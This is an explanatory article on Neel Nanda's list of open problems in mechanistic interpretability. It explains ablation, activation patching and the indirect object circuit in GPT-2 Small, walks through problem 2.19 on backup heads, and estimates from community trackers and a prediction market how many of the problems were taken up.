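# Open-problem lists with starter code as entry points to mechanistic interpretability

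## What a problem list contains and what a newcomer needs to use one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's weights and activations produce its outputs. The weights are numbers set during training, and the activations are intermediate numbers the network computes each time it runs. Researchers often compare the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Some do it out of scientific curiosity and some out of concern for safety, since a model that deceives its users may give the same answers as one that honestly helps them, and researchers could then distinguish the two only by their internals.

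Since 2022 several researchers have published problem lists, which are collections of research questions they hope other people will take up. Many of the questions come with starter code, such as a notebook, a software library or a ready-trained model, so that newcomers don't have to build the tools first. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, began one such list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, in December 2022 and wrote it mainly for people new to the field. One of its questions is roughly whether other heads compensate when a researcher ablates the earlier heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification. A newcomer needs to know what a head, a circuit and an ablation are before starting on it.

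### How a transformer predicts the next word

Most of the listed problems concern transformers, the type of network behind GPT-style language models. These models take in text and predict what comes next. A fixed procedure first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("ethernet" becomes "ether" and "net"). GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and many listed problems use, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

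The model converts each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the start of the residual stream, which every later part of the network reads. Researcher Stefan Heimersheim, under the forum name StefanHex, suggested in a January 2023 tutorial that beginners picture the stream as a set of lanes, one for each token. Each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers reads the stream and adds its output back in, so the final stream is the sum of the starting vectors and the layers' outputs.

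A transformer layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions, but never from a later token to an earlier one. Each attention head computes which positions to draw on and what to copy from them. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the residual stream at that position, then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that number.

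After the last layer, the model converts the final lane into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by *d*, the model gives the first token e^*d* times the probability of the second.

### What it means to find a circuit

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda describes a circuit as computing some features from others, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is Python code". He concedes that both terms are fuzzy.

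Indirect object identification is the standard example. Given "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads of seven kinds. Roughly, some heads pick out the names, others detect which name occurs twice, and a last group copies the name that does not repeat. Finding a circuit means working out an explanation like this, component by component, and testing it by interfering with the network.

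A test of that kind needs a measure of success, and the usual one for this task is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that accompanies Nanda's open-source library for examining language models, GPT-2 Small scores an average logit difference of 3.55 over eight prompts, which makes the right name more than 30 times as probable as the wrong one. The prompts come in pairs, and each name is the correct answer once per pair, so the model's general bias towards common names like John cancels out.

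### Three operations that the problems call for

**Ablation** means removing a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and measuring the damage. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, zeroing one head in the first layer raises the model's loss on a sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, so the typical probability on the right token falls from about 1.8% to 0.4%. (The explanatory text names head 7 and the code zeroes head 8, the sort of slip that a beginner working alone can lose an hour to.)

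Ablation is simple to run, but its results are easy to misread. Nanda points out that when a researcher deletes one important head from the indirect object circuit, a later "backup" head takes over part of its work, so the measured damage understates what the first head did. Zeroing a head can also overstate its role by pushing the network into a state that never occurred in training. For that reason, StefanHex rarely uses ablation.

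**Direct logit attribution** exploits the fact that the final residual stream is a sum. Because the step from stream to logits is almost linear, a researcher can split the logit difference into one contribution per component:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) ≈ Σ*c* (output of component *c*) · (*u*Mary − *u*John)

Each *u* is the direction in the stream that raises that name's logit. The sign is ≈ because the model rescales the stream just before the output, and researchers treat the scale as fixed. On the eight prompts in TransformerLens' demo, the method picks out a handful of the 144 heads. Heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 (counting from zero) push strongly towards the right name. Head 7 in layer 10 pushes towards the wrong name and on its own makes it about seven times more likely, which the demo doesn't explain. The method measures only what a component writes directly to the output, so it mostly misses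 the earlier heads that detect the repeated name.

**Activation patching** reaches those earlier parts. The researcher runs the model on a "clean" prompt and on a "corrupted" one that differs in a single detail, then repeats the corrupted run with one activation replaced by its value from the clean run. If the right answer comes back, that activation held the information that mattered. A score puts every patch on the same scale:

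(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

All three terms are logit differences. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored clean performance. TransformerLens' main notebook uses a prompt in which Mary gives the milk, so John is the right answer, and corrupts it by making John the giver. The clean difference is 4.276 and the corrupted difference is −2.738, so a patch that raised the difference to 0.769 would score one half. Patching each layer and position in turn shows that the decisive information stays on the second name until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last token.

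Such a map shows where the information is but not how the parts connect. It also depends on the choice of prompts. For example, comparing two sentences that differ in one name cannot reveal how the model works out that a name should come next, because that part of the computation is the same in both.

A newcomer can use these operations to investigate the question about ablated heads experimentally. They can zero the heads that detect repeated names, record the fall in the logit difference, and use direct logit attribution before and after the ablation to see whether any other head's contribution has grown.

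### Toy models, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A toy model is a very small network, trained on a simple task or on little data, that is easier to analyse than a real one. Some toy models do arithmetic, where the researcher already knows the correct algorithm or can at least recognise it. Others are language models with one to four layers. Nanda concedes that the arithmetic models are easier to study but less useful. The small language models have proved useful at least once, when researchers studying two-layer models discovered induction heads. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If an article has already mentioned Michael Jordan, for example, they help the model predict "Jordan" after the next "Michael". Researchers then found induction heads in every larger model they examined.

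Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that features share neurons. Nanda describes the underlying hypothesis that a network represents a feature as a direction in its activation space. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, yet GPT-2 Small has to distinguish 50,000 tokens before it represents anything else about the text. Directions that are not at right angles interfere. In the simplest arrangement, two features point in opposite directions along one axis, which works as long as they rarely occur together. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, the axis is in use about 2% of the time and the two collide in 0.01% of cases. Superposition makes networks harder to interpret because single neurons can respond to unrelated things, such as pictures of dice and pictures of poets.

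A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split a model's activations into many rarely active features. It maps each activation vector to a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Each position in the list is a candidate feature, which a researcher can inspect by looking at the texts that activate it. The technique became popular only after Nanda wrote his problem list, and in July 2024 he cited its absence as an example of how dated the list had become. A newcomer doesn't have to train a sparse autoencoder, because *SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) can import ones that others have trained.

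### The parts of an entry

A doctoral student with a good supervisor gets a manageable question, advice on which model to study, the lab's code, and someone who notices when a result looks wrong. An entry on a problem list can provide some of this, though entries vary widely in how much they include.

The question is the only essential part of an entry, and it means a newcomer doesn't need to know the literature well enough to see what is still open. Some entries contain only a question. One in Kunvar's *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, an online table of Nanda's problems, reads in full, "What's up with few-shot learning? How does it work?", though the table refers readers to the original posts for context.

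With a suggested model, a newcomer does not have to train one or risk choosing one in which the behaviour does not occur. One problem is to find out whether the indirect object circuit also arises in a set of models trained at Stanford, and its entry adds that the reader should be able to copy Redwood's code almost exactly. That hint is as useful as the question, since writing the code from scratch could take a beginner longer than running the experiment. Another entry, on how a transformer learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, links to existing code. Entries for toy problems describe a network small enough for the reader to train, such as a one-layer transformer whose only task is to output the previous token.

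Beginners also cannot tell a two-week problem from a two-year one, which is why some lists rate difficulty. Nanda rates problems from A to D, though he calls his ratings very rough guesses.

A newcomer also needs a way to find other people. Jay Bailey's *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* gave each of Nanda's problems a row, so that readers could sort by difficulty, see whether someone had already done the work, and leave a note if they wanted a partner. Nanda also pointed readers to two Discord servers. He had little capacity to mentor people himself, and he advised newcomers to approach junior researchers such as PhD students, who often respond. He also warned that research skill is hard to acquire without a mentor. A question, a model and code are enough to start, but a newcomer who misreads an ablation still needs someone to point it out.

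### TransformerLens and free notebooks

Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic and found few open-source tools for examining the internals of language models, though there were plenty for running or training them. He modelled its main features on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. A user loads a model by name and runs it with a single command that stores every internal activation. The user can also attach "hooks", short functions that read or replace an activation while the model is running. A hook of a few lines can ablate an activation by setting it to zero, and patching uses much the same function with a stored value instead of zero. Nanda's stated aim was to shorten the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result.

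Newcomers can use modest hardware because the models are small: GPT-2 Small has about 80 million parameters and fits on the processors available through Google Colab, a service that runs notebooks in a web browser and has a free tier. StefanHex told readers that a free Colab account and one weekend would be enough to start practical work on transformer circuits. His tutorial supports that estimate, at least for a known mechanism. He starts with a prompt that contains "Alex Hart" and then "Alex" again, patches in activations from a version with the surname "Carroll", and finds the effect spread over many layers of GPT-2. The pattern is clearer in a two-layer model, where he identifies two heads as the main parts of an induction circuit. He says he is pretty certain of the result and leaves a further check for a later post. One reader's notebook still ran out of memory on Colab, and the reader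 posted a repaired version in the comments.

Starter code also goes out of date. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* a new way of loading models that covers 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with the roughly 40 models advertised in the early notebooks. Older notebooks still run through a compatibility layer, but the function they use to load models is being phased out, and its replacement doesn't make certain adjustments to the weights by default. The demo of direct logit attribution relies on those adjustments, so a newcomer who uses its method with the new loader must turn them back on to get matching numbers.

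Newer methods have partly brought back the old difficulty. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the tools for finding feature circuits as complex and spread across several libraries, and they wrote their own library, *circuit-tracer*, to bring the steps together.

### Read, claimed, recorded, solved

Judging what a list achieved requires separating four outcomes. The first is that people **read** it. Nanda counted this as a use in its own right, and thought that someone who read only the introductory part of each post would still get an overview of the field. No table records readers, so nobody can count them.

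A problem is **claimed** when someone announces that they are working on it or would like to. Kunvar's table has a "Currently Working On" column, which people can fill in before they have produced anything. Contributors must date their entries so that later readers can tell whether the interest is recent. The row on how models choose the right pronoun contains only a name and a date in May 2023.

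**Some work recorded** means that the table points to existing work, such as a post, a paper or a code repository. The quality varies. For example, next to the problem of how models continue sequences like "1 2 3 4", a contributor describes finding components that several such tasks share, but calls the work, done at a hackathon, "rushed and crude".

**Solved** is the strictest outcome and means that someone has published an answer to the question as the list posed it, with evidence that others can check. The table has no column for it, and a filled cell under "Existing Work" does not imply it. Such a column would be hard to fill because the field has no settled standard of proof. Nanda acknowledges that interpretability researchers disagree about what kinds of evidence should count. The demo on indirect objects illustrates the difference in standards. It openly trades rigour for speed and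 presents its evidence as only suggestive, while Redwood's researchers needed a full paper to establish the same circuit.

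## Neel Nanda's 200 Concrete Open Problems

Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* on 28 December 2022. It has an introduction and nine posts, one for each category of problem, and its index lists a guide to basic skills before them. Nanda thought the field was so young that beginners could still make real discoveries, and wanted to support that view with specific questions others could try.

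Writing for newcomers shaped his choice of problems. He favoured concrete ones on which he thought it would be easiest to get traction, and he acknowledged that he had passed over many important directions because they were less concrete. He offered to discuss those separately with people who already had research experience. The list therefore records where Nanda thought a beginner could start at the end of 2022, which is not the same as what he thought mattered most. (By July 2024 he no longer recommended it as a source of problems.)

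He also set a modest standard for success, telling newcomers to pick a problem that excited them and to be happy if all they did was learn a lot. This advice was for people who believe they must master a long list of skills before trying any research, and for people who decide they are unsuited to it the first time they get stuck.

### The form of each post

Every category post has four parts: motivation, tips, resources and problems. In the post on circuits in real language models, the motivation is Redwood Research's work on indirect object identification. Nanda counted perhaps three well-understood circuits in the published literature on language models and wanted at least 20.

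The tips advise readers to start by treating the model as a black box and varying the input until the behaviour breaks. Readers should then form hypotheses, copy Nanda's exploratory notebook and run their own prompts through it, and turn to slower, more rigorous methods only once they have a rough idea of what is going on. Nanda also explained that a tractable task should have a single-token answer, one natural wrong answer to compare it with, and a sentence structure that is common in the training data. He advised that a free Colab notebook can roughly handle a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while a model with 20 billion probably needs several processors or one very expensive one.

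The resources are mainly Nanda's glossary and TransformerLens. Each problem has a number, a difficulty rating and, if Nanda found it exciting, an asterisk. In the post on circuits, 31 of the 37 numbered problems have an asterisk, so the asterisk does little to narrow the choice.

### The nine categories

The first category covers toy language models. A typical problem is to work out from the weights what a single neuron in a one-layer model computes, which Nanda believed nobody had done. "Circuits in the wild" covers models that weren't designed to be easy to study, such as GPT-2 Small. In the algorithmic category, readers train a small network to sort a list or add five-digit numbers, then look for the method it has learned. This category also includes problems on Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In the superposition category, readers start from published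 toy models, then investigate whether real language models pack features together in the same way.

The category on training dynamics covers how a network changes between its random starting weights and its finished form. One of Nanda's examples is a model that learns five-digit addition in sudden jumps, one for each digit. The problems on techniques and tooling involve finding cases where ablation, patching or direct logit attribution misleads, and automating the search for known types of attention head.

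One problem on image models is to look in the later layers for families of related neurons, like the families of curve detectors that earlier researchers found near the input. The reinforcement learning category, which covers agents that learn from rewards, includes the example of an agent that stays competent when its simulated world changes slightly but cuts down trees faster than they can grow back. The last category, learned features, points readers to Neuroscope, a website where Nanda shows the texts that most activate each neuron in several models. Readers guess what a neuron detects, then write new inputs to test the guess.

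### The ratings, and why there are 339 entries

Nanda's difficulty scale has four letters:

- **A**: a good beginner problem, which should take a few days to two weeks after some preparation.
- **B**: approachable for a beginner, but a substantial project of at least several weeks, and longer to do well. Partial progress should be much easier.
- **C**: harder or fuzzier, and perhaps a two- to three-month project for an intern. Nanda advised people who were just starting out against these.
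- **D**: an exciting and ambitious idea that still needs significant scoping and planning.

Nanda warned that the ratings are rough guesses, especially the time estimates. He gave a range, such as B–C, to problems where he saw both an easy and a hard version.

The sequence has far more than 200 entries if each row in the tracker counts as one. Kunvar's *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 339 rows, which break down as follows:

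| Category | Entries | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | 5 | 20 | 13 | 0 |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Superposition | 45 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 4 |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | 23 | 8 | 1 |
| Techniques and tooling | 59 | 10 | 33 | 14 | 2 |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
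| Learned features | 63 | 25 | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **339** | **64** | **169** | **91** | **15** |

About two thirds of the entries are rated A or B, as one would expect of a list for beginners, but the A problems are unevenly spread across topics. Learned features has 25 of the 64, and most of those 25 involve looking through neurons. Nanda later told an audience that OpenAI had released a better tool for that than Neuroscope. Beginners interested in image models or reinforcement learning have no A problems to start with.

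The letter counts are approximate. Jay Bailey's spreadsheet keeps Nanda's ranges, but Kunvar's copy has a single letter in every row, sometimes the first letter of the range and sometimes the last. For example, Nanda gave B–C both to counting objects in a text and to interpreting the translation heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, but the copy lists the first as B and the second as C.

The total of 339 also overstates the number of separate questions. Four rows are variants of one question, how attention-only models with three or four layers differ from those with two. Ten cover a single project, a tool for comparing two models. Six are "choose your own adventure" prompts, and one is to pick an open problem from the end of another paper.

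Splitting up the problems this way also changed their numbers. In the circuits category, the tracker separately numbers a harder variant that Nanda had left unnumbered, so its numbers for the problems that follow are one higher than his. For example, 2.18 in Nanda's post is 2.19 in the tracker. Nanda also used the number 2.25 twice, so from the second 2.25 onwards the tracker's numbers are two higher. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also drops final zeros, so 2.20 appears as a second 2.2. It omits many of Nanda's hints as well. His post suggests an explanation for why GPT-2 Small fails without its first MLP layer and some experiments to test it, but the matching row contains only the question.

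### The circuit behind problem 2.19

Problem 2.19, rated A, is to find out whether the earlier heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification have backups, as some of the later ones do. The row has no notebook or link, and the original post adds only that readers should first look at Nanda's explanation of the circuit paper.

That paper is *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who generated their prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small's average logit difference was 3.56, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test bed, reports only 79.7% accuracy for the model. The newer figure is probably lower because it requires the right name to rank above every other token, not just the wrong name.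 A newcomer should choose one measure before comparing results with anyone else's.

In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", Duplicate Token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record that the name has already occurred, and where. Induction heads also detect the repetition and its position, by looking for information about "John" that Previous Token heads have left on the word after the first "John".

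At the final word, "to", the S-Inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) collect this information from the second "John" and use it to steer the Name Mover heads away from both Johns. The Name Movers therefore attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two Negative Name Movers lower that logit, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from confident mistakes.

The researchers traced all this backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. It replaces what one head sends to a chosen destination with what it would have sent on a different prompt, while the other heads stay unchanged. When the destination was the output, the Name Movers had the largest effects. The researchers then made the Name Movers' queries the destination (a query is the vector that determines where a head attends) and found the S-Inhibition heads. Two more rounds led to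 the heads in the early layers.

The S-Inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name has repeated and one about where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues inverted each signal and found that a simple sum predicted the result with an average error of about 7% of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*

Each variable is 1 when the signal is intact and −1 when it is inverted. Inverting both signals took the measured difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored John almost as strongly as it had favored Mary. The model therefore relies on four heads for nearly all of its ability to do the task, which makes them a good place to look for backups.

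When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little before now contributed most of the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, and the Negative Name Movers reduced it less. The researchers labelled eight of these heads Backup Name Movers, although only four closely resemble the originals. Two copy both names equally, for example, and one mainly copies the wrong name. The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Problem 2.19 is to repeat their experiment further back in the circuit.

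Alexandre Variengien, one of the paper's authors, contributed many of the 11 problems that extend it, and several take up questions it left open. Problem 2.21 is to find out how Duplicate Token heads recognise a repeated name, which the researchers had no time to check. Problem 2.28 is to explain why, in the paper's tests, mentioning Mary a second time in a harmless extra sentence raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred John from 0.7% to 23.4%.

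### Running the experiment

The first step is to load GPT-2 Small in TransformerLens, generate prompts from the paper's templates and check that the average logit difference is near 3.56. If it is not, the prompts or the code contain a mistake, and later results will not mean much.

The newcomer must then decide what to put in place of an ablated head's output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from using zero, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output even when it carries no information about the prompt. They used the head's mean output over a reference set of prompts instead. The choice of reference set matters a great deal for problem 2.19, because one name occurs twice in every ordinary prompt. The mean output of a Duplicate Token head over those prompts therefore still signals that a name has been repeated. Someone who substituted that mean would remove very little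 and might report a backup that did not exist. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over prompts with three different names, separately for each template.

Ablating the three Name Movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero), is a useful check at this stage. The logit difference should fall only to about 3.4. Code that reproduces this known case of backup can be trusted to study new cases.

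The next step is to choose which earlier heads to ablate. The table lists each class of head in the circuit and the logit difference that remained after Wang and colleagues removed that class. They measured this on the isolated circuit, after ablating every head outside the 26.

| Class | Heads | Logit difference without the class |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | 1.31 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0.60 |
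| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 0.97 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.24 |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 2.11 |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 |

The eight Backup Name Movers make up the remaining class. The intact circuit scored 2.62 in these runs. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say it reaches 87% of the full model's 3.56, or about 3.1, so these figures are better for comparing classes than as exact targets.

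Head 8.10 is a sensible starting point. The score was 1.01 when it was the only S-Inhibition head left in the circuit, the highest for any of the four alone. The newcomer can ablate it at the final token, then the other three one at a time, then all four together. They can then do the same for the induction and Duplicate Token heads at the second "John".

Chatbots can get the head numbers wrong, so it is worth checking them against Wang and colleagues' paper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 answer that describes the circuit fairly well but credits it to Anthropic and gives 5.8 and 6.9 as the standard induction heads. Wang and colleagues found that 5.5 and 6.9 were the clear cases and 5.8 was only a "fuzzy" one.

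### What would count as an answer

The simplest measurement is the full model's logit difference after the ablation. If it falls to around 0.24 without the four S-Inhibition heads, as it does in the isolated circuit, nothing has taken over and the answer for that class is no. If it stays above 3, as it does without the Name Movers, something has taken over. The result may well fall in between, in which case the newcomer needs a test to distinguish a backup head from one that was already doing part of the same job.

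One such test is to ablate the suspected backup too. Let *D* be the fall in the full model's logit difference when certain heads are missing, *a* the original head and *b* the suspected backup. If the two did separate jobs, their losses would roughly add up. A backup should show

*D*(*a* and *b*) > *D*(*a*) + *D*(*b*)

because *b* matters much more once *a* has gone. Two heads that always share a job can produce the same inequality, however, so the newcomer also has to show that *b* behaves differently after the ablation. Direct logit attribution will not reveal this for a replacement S-Inhibition head, which would work through the Name Movers and write little to the output itself. The better method is the one that found the S-Inhibition heads in the first place: measure every head's effect on the Name Movers' queries by path patching, ablate 8.10, then measure again and look for heads whose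 effect has grown.

Even a real recovery may not mean that another head has taken over the missing function. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that head 10.7 mainly lowers the logit of a word that earlier parts of the model are about to copy from the text. When they ablated the Name Movers, 10.7 and the other negative head had much less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the compensation. The same could happen when a head earlier in the circuit is ablated. Without an S-Inhibition head, the Name Movers copy "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads should also suppress it less, and part of the lost logit difference would return.

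In the circuit paper, removing the third Name Mover head when 9.9 and 10.0 were already missing raised the isolated circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11. A newcomer who ablated the head only at that stage would conclude that it lowers the score.

Wang and colleagues had already gathered some evidence on problem 2.19, although the entry does not mention it. They removed whole classes of head from both the full model and the isolated circuit and compared the results. They reported small gaps, which suggests that no large group of heads outside the 26 in the circuit compensates when a single early class is removed. They seem to use "small" loosely, since removing the Name Movers lowered the circuit's score by about a fifth and the full model's by only 5%. The comparison also cannot detect compensation by heads inside the circuit, because both versions contain them.

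When the researchers instead searched for the combinations that separated the two most, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets they found mixed Name Movers with induction and Previous Token heads, and they could not say what the sets had in common. Losing one early class will therefore plausibly cause straightforward damage, while the interesting behaviour will appear when heads from several classes fail together.

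Later research has made backups look more common but has not settled the question for these heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated, even in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual heads on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that many heads in later layers have partial backups. However, it selected tokens by each head's direct effect on the output, and the S-Inhibition, induction and Duplicate Token heads affect the output mostly through other heads.

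Nanda's A rating is fair for the first half of the problem. Within days, a beginner with working code can measure the damage from ablating each early class of heads. Showing that some other head has taken over requires path patching and a second round of ablations, which is closer to the several weeks he allowed for a B problem.

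## How many of the 200 problems were taken up

People could record their work on Nanda's problems in Jay Bailey's Google Sheet, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, or in a Coda document that Kunvar made as a more convenient copy. These records show only roughly how many problems people took up. The share with any recorded work ranges from about 4% to 14.5%, depending on which document one counts and which total one divides by.

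### How an entry got into the tracker

Both documents have an "Existing Work" column, meant for completed documents, and a "Currently Working On" column, where people claim problems. Kunvar's *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds a "Help Wanted" column, where people looking for a collaborator or mentor describe the help they want.

Contributors add entries as comments, which other readers can see immediately, and the maintainer then approves them. Approval presumably keeps out junk, but the instructions include no standard for completed work and no check on whether a linked document answers the question in its row.

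Bailey also asked readers to report any work they knew of, including other people's, because the sheet was partly meant to prevent duplicated work. A link under "Existing Work" may therefore come from the researcher who did the work or from a reader who thought a paper was relevant. This helps newcomers see what has already been done on a problem, but it makes the column a poor measure of what the list achieved.

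Claims stay in the table after people lose interest in the problems. Kunvar's April 2023 claim on problem 4.1 is still listed next to a link to someone else's answer. Most people dated their claims as instructed, but a claim on sorting variable-length lists has no date, and "5/7/23" on another row could mean May or July.

### The prediction market's count

The only public total comes from *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a prediction market on Manifold, where users bet play money on questions and a market's price serves as the traders' joint forecast. Its creator opened it on 20 July 2023 and promised to settle it at the fraction of all the problems that had existing work listed from before 1 January 2025. On the opening day, 12 problems had existing work listed.

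When the market closed, its creator used code to compare the two documents and counted 29 problems. The Google Sheet had 28, and the Coda document had one that the sheet lacked, which the creator identified as problem 6.2. The 29 problems are 14.5% of the 200, which the creator rounded down to 14%, partly because the sheet's 28 problems are exactly 14%.

The 29 problems are rows in a table of 339, so they make up about 8.6% of it. Dividing by the 200 in Nanda's title would inflate the share. Some of the 339 rows are variants of a single question, but anyone merging them would have to merge the variants among the 29 too. For example, the recorded work in the tooling category covers automatic searches for previous token heads, duplicate token heads and induction heads, three rows that could easily be one.

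| Count | Problems | Share of 200 | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the market opened, July 2023 | 12 | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Final count, both documents | 29 | 14.5% | 8.6% |
| Final count, Google Sheet only | 28 | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Kunvar's copy only | 13 | 6.5% | 3.8% |

The final count may include problem 6.20, on finding induction heads automatically, twice. Kunvar's documents drop final zeros, so they list it as 6.2, which is also the number of Nanda's problem on finding cases where direct logit attribution fails. Kunvar's *Card View for COP* (COP stands for "concrete open problems") shows work on the induction heads problem but none on the logit attribution problem. Kunvar's page for the category, *Tooling and Automation*, is consistent with this because it leaves out the three problems with recorded work, including 6.20, but still lists the logit attribution problem. The Google Sheet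 writes 6.20 in full, so a program that matched the sheet and the card view by number would have treated "6.2" and "6.20" as different problems. If the sheet had already marked 6.20, the correct total was 28.

The table also shows that the two documents have diverged. The market's rules named Kunvar's copy as the preferred source, but 28 of the 29 problems came from the sheet, and Kunvar's copy marks only 13. If the opening figure of 12 came from Kunvar's copy, much of the apparent rise over the next 17 months reflects a change of source. Some of the rise is real, since the sheet links to an explanation from October 2023 of how transformers add numbers and to several papers from 2024.

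The market's title and the creator's closing note both call the problems "solved", but the rule counted any problem whose row had an entry under "Existing Work". A hackathon project that its own contributor called crude counted as much as a peer-reviewed paper would have. Even under this loose rule, the count was lower than traders had expected earlier, when the Manifold price stood at 23%, or 46 of the 200 problems. The market was very small, and its most successful trader made 24 units of play money, so the price is weak evidence of what people in the field expected.

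### Recorded work by category

The sheet's first 98 rows cover all the problems in the first three categories, plus four on superposition. As of September 2025, 18 of those rows had recorded work.

This figure depends on how one treats a few odd rows. Here, a row counts if it links to or describes a document, paper, notebook or code on that row's problem. A name with a date is only a claim, even if the person has added a link to their code, so problem 3.21 doesn't count because its entry consists of a date, a first name and a repository. Problem 3.3, on how a network does modular addition, doesn't count either, because its row lists a notebook on finding the largest number in a list and an effort to formalise that result in Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs. Finding the largest number is the subject of problem 3.5, whose row mentions what looks like the same work.

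The count of 18 includes problem 2.19, on whether the earlier heads in the indirect object circuit have backups. Its row in Kunvar's copy has no link, but its row in the sheet links to a Google document with no author or description. Leaving it out would give 17, while keeping it and adding problems 3.3 and 3.21 would give 20.

| Category | Entries | Recorded work in the sheet's first 98 rows | Recorded work in Kunvar's copy |
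|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | 6 | 4 |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 10 | 4 |
| Superposition | 45 | 2 (of 4 rows) | 1 |
| Training dynamics | 38 | – | 0 |
| Techniques and tooling | 59 | – | 3 |
| Image models | 18 | – | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | – | 1 |
| Learned features | 63 | – | 0 |
| **Total** | **339** | **18 (of 98 rows)** | **13** |

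If 28 problems on the sheet had recorded work at the start of 2025, and no more than about 18 of them were in the first 98 rows, then roughly ten were in the other 241 rows. That is about 4% of those rows, against 18% of the first 98. Readers starting at the top of a long list and tiring might explain part of this difference, but not all of it, because the problems on toy language models come first and have no recorded work.

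Clear goals seem to have mattered more. Algorithmic problems have a right answer for the network to produce, and often a textbook algorithm to compare with. Of the seven beginner problems in this category, four have recorded work, two have only claims, and one, on sequences in which each number depends on the previous two, has neither. In the next, harder group, the first five problems have recorded work and the last five have none. By contrast, many of the toy language model problems are open-ended comparisons, such as how a two-layer model differs from a one-layer model, and it is hard to tell when they are finished.

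Nanda's difficulty ratings predicted take-up fairly well. In the first 98 rows, going by the single-letter ratings in Kunvar's copy, contributors recorded work on 7 of the 18 A problems (39%), 8 of the 54 B problems (15%), 3 of the 24 C problems (13%) and neither of the two D problems. The gap between A and B also appears across Kunvar's whole copy, which marks 11% of the A problems and 2% of the B problems.

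Existing code didn't guarantee interest, though. Problem 3.13, on how a transformer learns linear regression from the examples in its prompt, came with a link to code, but neither document lists any work on it or a claim to it. By contrast, there is recorded work on repeating the indirect object analysis on Stanford's models, a problem for which Nanda expected people to copy Redwood's code almost exactly. Two cases can't settle how much code helps, but they suggest that a newcomer needs a known result to reproduce as well as code to run.

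The only reinforcement learning problem that Kunvar marks outside the first 98 rows is 8.8, which is to apply transformer methods to a decision transformer, a model that chooses actions by treating them as the next items in a sequence. The lack of marked work on learned features is more surprising, since that category has 25 of the 64 A problems.

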